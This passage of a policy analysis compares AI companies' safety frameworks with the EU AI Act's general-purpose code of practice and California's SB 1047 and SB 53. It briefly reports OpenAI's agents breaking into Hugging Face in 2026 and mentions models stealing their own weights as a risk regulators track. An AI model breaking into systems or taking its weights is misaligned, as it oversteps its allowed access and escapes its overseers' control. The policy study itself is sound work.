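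The order of events suggests that the companies influenced the EU more than the EU influenced them, which is mostly right for 2023 and 2024. The evidence is more mixed for the period after the code appeared.

### The negotiation of 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal regulated uses of AI. For example, it classed software for screening job applicants as "high-risk" and imposed heavy duties on its providers, but it had no obvious place for a model that could screen applicants, write poems and debug code. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also had to agree to the text.

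Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. It wanted binding duties for the provider of any "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The provider would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, test the model throughout its development, and register it in an EU database. These duties did not depend on the model's capabilities, so a start-up with a modest model would have had the same ones as OpenAI with GPT-4. They also did not mention weapons or self-replication, which Anthropic's RSP addressed three months later.

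OpenAI had been lobbying on the question since 2022. According to documents that Time magazine published in June 2023, the company had told European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, but could be used in high-risk ways. Parliament's text kept foundation models out of the high-risk class, as OpenAI wanted, but gave them a separate list of duties. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he took this back within days.

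Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and so negotiated on behalf of the member states' governments. In October it proposed light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported initial progress on that basis. Anthropic's RSP, then a month old, also called for stricter safeguards for more capable models, but there is no evidence that either side took the idea from the other, and both could easily have reached it independently.

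In November, Germany, France and Italy came out against the plan. Taylor Wessing attributed the reversal to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies. The best known, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were building foundation models with far less money than their American rivals. In a joint paper, quoted by TechInformed from a Reuters report, the three governments stressed that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models themselves.

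France, Germany and Italy proposed fairly modest requirements. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions.

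Self-regulation became the main point of dispute because it determined whether anyone could enforce a company's commitments. France, Germany and Italy did not want to write what Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported as "untested norms" into law, and their concern was reasonable, since methods for testing such models were immature. But a company could abandon a code that carried no penalties as soon as a competitor pulled ahead. The proposed code also asked for little compared with other voluntary commitments of the time. In September, Anthropic had committed to model cards for its current models and to much more for dangerous ones, while the three governments were proposing to ask Mistral for roughly the model cards alone.

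Taylor Wessing warned that the dispute could jeopardize the whole Act. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and on 8 December, after three days of talks, the negotiators reached a similar deal. Providers of all general-purpose models would have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of models with "systemic risk" would have more. The deal also included codes of practice, but unlike the codes the three governments had proposed, these would explain how to meet binding duties. A company that ignored a code would still have those duties and could be fined.

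### Which models have systemic risk, and what their developers must do

Article 51 of the EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law firm Steptoe explains as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also put a model in the class by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

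The Act defines this class relative to models at the frontier, whereas the companies' capability thresholds mostly do not depend on what other models can do. One such threshold is whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. The Act's definition of systemic risk is also broader than the companies' idea of catastrophe, and covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

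The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the developers of these models four extra duties:

- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- to assess and reduce possible systemic risks at the level of the EU;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

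The first and last of Article 55's four obligations, on model evaluation and cybersecurity, resemble what seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023. None of the four mentions a safety framework, a capability threshold or a pause, so a developer could in principle satisfy Article 55 without writing anything that looks like a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

Safety frameworks come into the EU AI Act through Article 56, which tells the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The office could invite model developers to help draw one up, with support from academics, civil society and other companies. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August of that year. Developers therefore had a good reason to take part, because they might otherwise face rules they had not commented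 on.

Signing the code is optional. It gives companies a recognized way to demonstrate compliance until a formal European technical standard exists. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company is complying with the law, for those formal standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* therefore overstates the code's effect when it says that companies following it receive this presumption.

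### From the first draft to the final text

The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs in autumn 2024 to lead the drafting. Those responsible for safety and security included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research organization that was already writing about frontier regulation before the first RSP. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers.

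The first draft of the code came out in November 2024 and already required a "Safety and Security Framework". Its systemic risks were similar to those in the companies' own frameworks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The draft also listed large-scale discrimination, which none of the three early frameworks included as a catastrophic risk.

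Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) records two more drafts, in December 2024 and March 2025. The drafters cut the safety commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final text. By then, discrimination had moved off the list of risks that every signatory must assess, and automated research had become part of loss of control. Four risks remained on that list: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation. The code missed its May deadline and appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect.

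In April 2025, before the code was finished, Lily Stelling and colleagues published *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, which examined how much of the third draft companies were already doing. For each measure under the draft's sixteen safety commitments, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety frameworks and model cards, and extracted the relevant passages. They found such passages from at least five companies for a majority of the measures.

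This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of their subjects. It is weaker evidence that companies already met the requirements, because a passage can be relevant to a measure but require much less. Stelling and her co-authors made no claim about compliance. Two drafts of the code were already public when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks, so a match between those frameworks and the code could reflect influence in either direction.

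### What the required framework must contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the final text on the nonprofit's website, opens with the framework. Besides a general description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, it must contain:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run lighter tests, and why it chose them;
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including risk tiers;
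- the safeguards that each tier would call for;
- estimates of when the company expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, and by what process;
- who in the company is responsible for what;
- how the company will update the framework.

Most of this resembles Anthropic's RSP. A tier must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, which makes it a capability threshold, and the safeguards attached to it make an if-then commitment. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, just as Anthropic defined ASL-3 in 2023 while its models were still at ASL-2. The forecasts also have a precedent in the RSP.

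The chapter's strongest rule is that signatories will only continue to develop, sell or use a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests. Like Anthropic's original pause, this rule covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own risk tiers, writes the criteria and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It has to justify its choices to the AI Office, though it could still justify a high tolerance for risk.

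### Where the code asks for more than the early frameworks

| Subject | Early frameworks | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Anthropic planned external audits from ASL-4; OpenAI promised outside audits | Independent evaluators before release, with two exceptions |
| Informing a regulator | No general duty | The full framework, and a report on each model |
| Serious incidents | No deadline for telling a regulator | First report within two to 15 days |
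| Changes to the framework | Board approval at Anthropic | A dated changelog with reasons, and regular reviews |
| Testing intervals | Every fourfold (Anthropic) or twofold (OpenAI) increase in effective compute | The company chooses its own and justifies them |

The code's biggest additions concern external evaluators and governments. They address complaints by Anderson-Samways and colleagues that the first RSP postponed external audits and promised governments almost nothing. Qualified independent evaluators must test a model in addition to the company's own staff. A developer can skip the independent testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if an early search found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty.

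A company must normally give the AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behavior as well as its scores. Companies must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Under the American order, companies had to share results only from tests they had chosen to run, whereas signatories of the European code promise to run the tests and justify their decision to release the model.

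The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that involved its model, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include theft of the model's weights by a person or the model itself.

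A later assessment suggests that company documents were still far from this standard after the code came out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

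The code covers several of the gaps. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, whereas the code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The code offers companies an example arrangement in which at least one executive oversees risk and does not also run research or products.

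The code helps less with defining how much risk a company will tolerate. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, partly because the frameworks relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable". The code is also built around the word "acceptable". It requires measurable tiers but does not set a probability of disaster above which a company must stop.

The scores are harsh partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of accidents to learn from. They also measure documents, so a company that does more than it writes down will look worse than it is. The researchers also had a connection to one of the twelve companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates. They did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose founder, Siméon Campos, is a co-author, and Campos (2025) mentions in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework.

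### Who signed and who refused

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM among the code's signatories. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after their governments had tried to keep foundation models out of the law. Only a few signatories have models advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter. The chairs wrote that chapter assuming it would apply to five to 15 companies.

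Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. His claim about scope has some support in Article 55, which does not require a framework, risk tiers or outside evaluators. But Article 56 expressly provides for codes with measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, which would be hard to write without adding detail.

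xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said the rest of the code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI was the only leading developer to choose among the chapters, and it accepted the one that resembles a safety framework. This fits the view that the safety chapter added the fewest new requirements. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories.

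Companies that refuse to sign the code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to meet the same four duties as its competitors and find another way to show that it does, and xAI has to do the same for its transparency and copyright duties.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for new models until August 2026 and cannot enforce them for models already on the market until August 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the office could engage with companies informally before August 2026 and could compel them afterward. During the first year, the office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still prefers to try these talks first.

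In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began on time.

The Commission can now request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 people. A year earlier, the chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

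The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, so the office already had a serious case to consider. When a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is the strongest measure in the Act, and Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the matter as the first real test of the rules.

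### Which way the influence ran

Very little in the early frameworks can be traced to the European talks of 2023. Anthropic's RSP acknowledged European proposals only in general terms. The main European proposal at the time was Parliament's June text, whose most distinctive concerns, such as the environment and the rule of law, do not appear in the RSP. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework ten days after the December deal, but it had chosen its main risk categories by October. Google DeepMind's framework came out after Parliament had approved the final Act, and Dragan and colleagues connected it with a British idea. None of the three companies sorted its models by systemic risk or adopted the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

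The prospect of a European law may still have made companies more willing to write safety frameworks, but if so, it had less effect on the frameworks' wording.

Influence in the other direction, from the companies' commitments to European law, is easier to trace. In July 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would test whether models could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" in cyberattacks, and whether they could "self-replicate". The G7 countries used nearly the same language in a code of conduct that October. So does recital 110 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage that lists the risks "international approaches" had identified. The safety chapter of the code of practice cites that recital as a basis for its four compulsory risks, and its entry on cyber offense again mentions vulnerability discovery and operational use. The wording is too specific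 to have appeared four times by chance, so a list that American companies had agreed with the White House, and had probably largely supplied, reached European law through the G7.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the principles behind its RSP and similar policies had helped inform the EU code. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the code's structure supports the claim, and AI Frontiers also likened the framework the code requires to the companies' existing policies.

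Some of what looks borrowed from the companies, however, came from other sources. The code requires security against non-state attackers, which it defines as roughly equal to "ten experienced, professional individuals in cybersecurity" with several months and up to €1 million. This definition follows almost word for word a category in RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, which the code mentions elsewhere. Anthropic's first RSP had drawn on the same research, so a resemblance between the code and the RSP on security is little evidence that either shaped the other.

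After July 2025, the code itself began to influence work on safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template published that autumn, drew primarily on the EU code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies and California's SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared companies' frameworks with the code's measures, using the code as a benchmark.

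The code's clearest possible effect on a company's framework concerns manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, the opposite of what the code's drafters were asking for. But in September, two months after the final text was published and after Google had signed, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", the exact name of the code's fourth risk. Google DeepMind attributed the addition to its own research, and that research may also have played a part. Still, the timing and the shared name make this better evidence of European influence than anything in the frameworks of 2023 and 2024.

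Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund note is separate from the RSP. This separation has let the two documents diverge. The RSP no longer contains the pause commitment, but Anthropic is still a signatory of the European code, which commits it to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

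## California's SB 1047 and its safety and security protocols

California nearly went further than the EU, which left safety frameworks to a voluntary code. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have prohibited companies from training a very large model until they had written a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol (SSP). Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

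Wiener had proposed the idea a year earlier in SB 294, an outline bill meant to gather comments. TIME reported on the bill on 13 September 2023, six days before Anthropic published its RSP. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from Wiener's office, announced that AI developers would have to "practice responsible scaling". They would disclose which risks they tested for, what they would do at signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities.

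This nearly describes the RSP, but Anthropic cannot have written its policy in six days, and Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had worked on it for months. The bill and the policy more likely drew on a shared source. The drafters of SB 294 had consulted the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, praised the bill. ARC Evals, which Anthropic thanked in the RSP, was part of that center.

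### From training to release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The 2023 executive order used the same number of operations. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold but not the cost threshold.

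The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that acted with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

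Under SB 1047, a company planning to spend $150 million in early 2026 to train a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations would first have to protect the model against hackers, including well-funded ones, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy it controls. It would also have to write a safety and security protocol with safeguards that would amount to reasonable care against critical harms. The protocol would have to state when the company would carry out a full shutdown, how it would change the protocol, and how it would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, poses an unreasonable risk. The protocol's requirements would have to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

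The company then puts senior staff in charge of compliance and publishes the protocol, redacting it where necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety or legally confidential information. It sends the same version to the attorney general, who can ask for the full text.

The company can test the model freely, but before using it for anything else, the company has to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. This applies to internal use as well as release, so the company cannot use the model to work on its own software before completing these steps. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains, the company may not use or release the model.

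Within 30 days of the release, the chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The statement must assess the risk that following the protocol will not be enough to prevent a critical harm. The company must submit a new statement and hire an independent auditor every year. It must also report any theft of the model's weights within 72 hours if the theft increases the risk of a critical harm.

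If the company violates these rules and the violation causes injury, property damage or theft, or poses an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, which is $15 million for this model. The maximum for a later violation is 30 percent, or $45 million. The attorney general can also seek damages. If the company wrote a poor protocol but caused no such harm or threat, it would not owe this penalty, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order it to comply. An order to withdraw the model would probably be worse than the fine for a company that can spend $150 million on one training run.

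### The protocol beside Anthropic's first RSP

| Subject | RSP 1.0 (September 2023) | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million |
| Baseline for misuse | What search engines and textbooks already offer | What an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |
| Thresholds | Safety levels defined by capability | None |
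| Tests | At every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | A procedure the company chooses, and an assessment before use or release |
| Stopping | Pause training if the next level's safeguards are not ready | No use or release at an unreasonable risk; shutdown conditions the company chooses |
| Person in charge | Responsible Scaling Officer, who reports to the board | Senior staff; a top executive signs a yearly statement |
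| Changes to the document | Board approval | A procedure the company chooses; publication within 30 days |
| Outside audits | From ASL-4 | Every year from 2026 |
| Informing government | Very little | Protocol, compliance statements, audit reports and incidents |
| Enforcement | None from outside | Lawsuits by the attorney general |

Both documents call for tests, safeguards, a responsible person, conditions for stopping and a way to make changes. But the bill left out the capability thresholds and safety levels that Anthropic had built the RSP around. A developer could have complied with a single set of safeguards for all its covered models, as long as those safeguards amounted to reasonable care.

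The bill's threshold for financial damage was at least 200 times lower than Anthropic's, so it covered disasters that would not have counted as catastrophic under the RSP. Its largest additions were things a company cannot easily create for itself, such as a state's power to sue and legal protection for employees who report problems to the attorney general. Annual audits were an exception, since Anthropic could have promised them in 2023.

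The bill would also have made companies' frameworks matter in court. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of its protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This comparison would have put pressure on whichever company had the weakest protocol, though not much if every company's protocol was weak. But the bill would also have given companies a reason to promise less, since breaking an ambitious promise might look worse in court than keeping a modest one.

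### Six months of amendments

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, the bill required a protocol only from developers that could not make a "positive safety determination" about their model. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March version, explains that a developer first had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that made this determination would certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state body called the Frontier Model Division.

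Industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to make a safety determination before training a model but couldn't make one without testing the model. The committee replied that the associations had misread the bill, which only required a developer to decide whether it could make the determination. If it couldn't, as the committee expected would be true of most developers, it could still train the model with safeguards in place.

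The committee was right about the text, but it was still odd to ask for a sworn judgment about a model that did not exist. By June the determination had become a "limited duty exemption", and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed abolishing it, so that every developer of a covered model would need a protocol. The change made the bill stricter, but also more like the companies' own frameworks, which did not exempt a frontier model from testing based on a prediction.

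| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a protocol | Developers that cannot rule out a hazardous capability | All developers of covered models | All developers of covered models |
| Standard | Protocol adequate to prevent critical harms | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models | Attorney general and Government Operations Agency, with the Board approving the agency's rules |
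| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate needed for release from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
| Minimum cost of compute | None | $100 million | $100 million |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the standard's focus from results to conduct. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster would have had trouble showing that it had provided reasonable assurance, but it could have met the reasonable care standard if it had tested thoroughly and was still wrong. California law already held people responsible for injuries they caused through a lack of ordinary care, so courts would have been applying a familiar idea.

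The March version of the bill required developers to follow "covered guidance", which included the safety practices of developers of comparable models, so one company's framework might have become compulsory for its competitors. The final, amended bill required developers only to consider industry best practices.

### Anthropic's letters on penalties and liability

Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. In its letter of 23 July to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the company called the bill's protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to frameworks such as its own RSP and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By then it had applied the RSP to two major product launches, and it considered this a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It wanted the law to require companies to have such plans and be honest about them.

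Anthropic did not want the state to decide what went into companies' safety and security protocols. Under the July version of the bill, California could have sued a company for large penalties over an inadequate protocol even if nobody had been hurt, which Anthropic called pre-harm enforcement. The company argued that nobody knew yet which measures worked. Its own leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and still found many ambiguities during the first launch under it. Anthropic warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might lock the industry into bad practices. It also thought it impractical to describe every test in full before a training run that could last months.

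Anthropic proposed relying on liability instead. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had been weaker than best practice or the applicable standards and this weakness had played a material part in causing the harm, even if someone else had misused the model. In its letter, Anthropic distinguished this from holding a manufacturer liable for a terrorist's use of its laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent an attack, while an AI developer can train its model not to help.

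Anthropic's point about immature methods was a good reason not to write detailed tests into law in 2024. It was a weaker reason to rely on liability, because a court cannot collect more than a company has, and an engineered pandemic could cost far more. Anthropic wrote that honest skeptics of catastrophic risk could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but most of the danger would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

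Anthropic also had interests on both sides. It already had a framework, so a law requiring one would have added little to its burden while binding competitors, such as Meta, that had none. But the liability clause it suggested would have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits too.

On 15 August, Wiener amended the bill and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the newspaper that the amendments seemed to be "more about optics than substance".

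The final text suggests the changes were substantial. It made the quality of a protocol relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked, and dropped the rules on uniform pricing. But it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. It also kept whistleblower protections for contractors and the requirement that cloud providers check their customers.

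Under the amended SB 1047, the attorney general could still seek penalties over an imminent threat and court orders over any violation. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a letter on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company judged that the bill was halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still worried that courts could issue orders before any harm had occurred, and that the Government Operations Agency could set binding rules for auditors.

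Anthropic also acknowledged in its August letter that some companies had no voluntary framework, that others had vague ones, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results. It thought prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

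OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that risks such as biological weapons were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. OpenAI did not mention its own Preparedness Framework in the letter.

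Wiener called the threat to leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians (Fortune, 2024). In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), he stressed that OpenAI had not criticized any particular provision and that the bill asked companies to do safety evaluations they had already promised. The first point was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board but did not dispute what a protocol had to contain.

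Two days later, two former OpenAI employees made a similar case in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that AI developers had largely agreed to the bill's requirements in their commitments to the White House and at Seoul. They thought the main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises. They also alleged that GPT-4's early deployment in India had violated OpenAI's internal safety procedures.

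Their argument works well for testing, security and published frameworks, but less well for the rest of the bill, because no company had promised the White House that it would accept penalties, pay damages or let employees take complaints to a state attorney general. A company could sincerely support its own framework and still object to those parts. OpenAI did not make that distinction in its letter, though it would have been a stronger reply than the warning about companies leaving.

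Meta objected to the bill's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but they could still be responsible for versions that others had modified. In June the Assembly committee had doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of such versions. It noted that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) could begin to change a model's behavior, whereas GPT-4's original training had reportedly used 13 trillion.

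In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly criticized which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

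Newsom did not criticize the protocols themselves. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. His criticisms were hard to address together because covering smaller models would have extended the bill to the start-ups whose innovation he wanted to protect.

### The frameworks published or revised in 2024

If the bill changed any company's framework, it was most likely one published while the bill was under debate or soon afterward. Google DeepMind published its framework in May, when the bill still required a protocol only from developers that could not clear their models in advance. The framework includes no similar clearance step.

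Magic, a start-up building AI for programming, had an "AGI Readiness Policy" by July. Magic was not among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May, so the deadline in those commitments does not explain the policy. No public evidence connects the policy with SB 1047 either.

SB 1047 is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's revised RSP. Version 2 was published in October 2024, about two weeks after the veto. It promised that a third party would review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. The bill would have required a yearly independent audit of compliance, and Anthropic's staff had studied its audit rules and complained about them in August.

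Still, Anderson-Samways and colleagues had publicly criticized the RSP's late audits months earlier, and Anthropic may have reached the same conclusion from its own experience. The bill could plausibly have influenced this one promise, but Anthropic's letters show only that the company knew what the bill required.

The bill apparently did not persuade companies without frameworks to write them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all waited for the Seoul deadline, four months after the bill was vetoed. Waiting made sense for a company that expected a veto or further amendments, since the bill's requirements for a protocol changed in June and again in August.

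### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a much narrower law than SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it, but does not set standards for how safe their models must be.

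SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not ban them from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

In one respect, though, SB 53 is closer to the companies' frameworks than SB 1047 was, because it requires a developer's framework to describe the thresholds used to identify dangerous capabilities and the safeguards applied as a result. The committee added the threshold requirement in July, following the experts' report. The framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

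SB 53 would require the developer of the $150 million model to have a framework only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company would have to publish a short report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses. Both would have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A company above the revenue threshold that broke its own framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million, compared with $15 million for a first harmful violation of SB 1047.

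SB 53 contains much of what Anthropic had failed to get in SB 1047 a year earlier. It gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, excludes contractors from its whistleblower protections and exempts lawful activity by the federal government. It also lets companies decide what their frameworks contain but penalizes them for dishonesty. Anthropic supported the bill. Other companies and trade groups had also lobbied against SB 1047, so Anthropic may not have been responsible for every change.

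In 2024, Anthropic had called liability after a catastrophe the core of its plan and warned that, with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak practices and face little beyond public disapproval. SB 53 creates no new liability for harms, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature therefore adopted Anthropic's proposal to make frameworks public without the liability meant to make them effective. The press release presented the bill as a way to codify the companies' voluntary commitments, much as Wiener's office had presented SB 1047.

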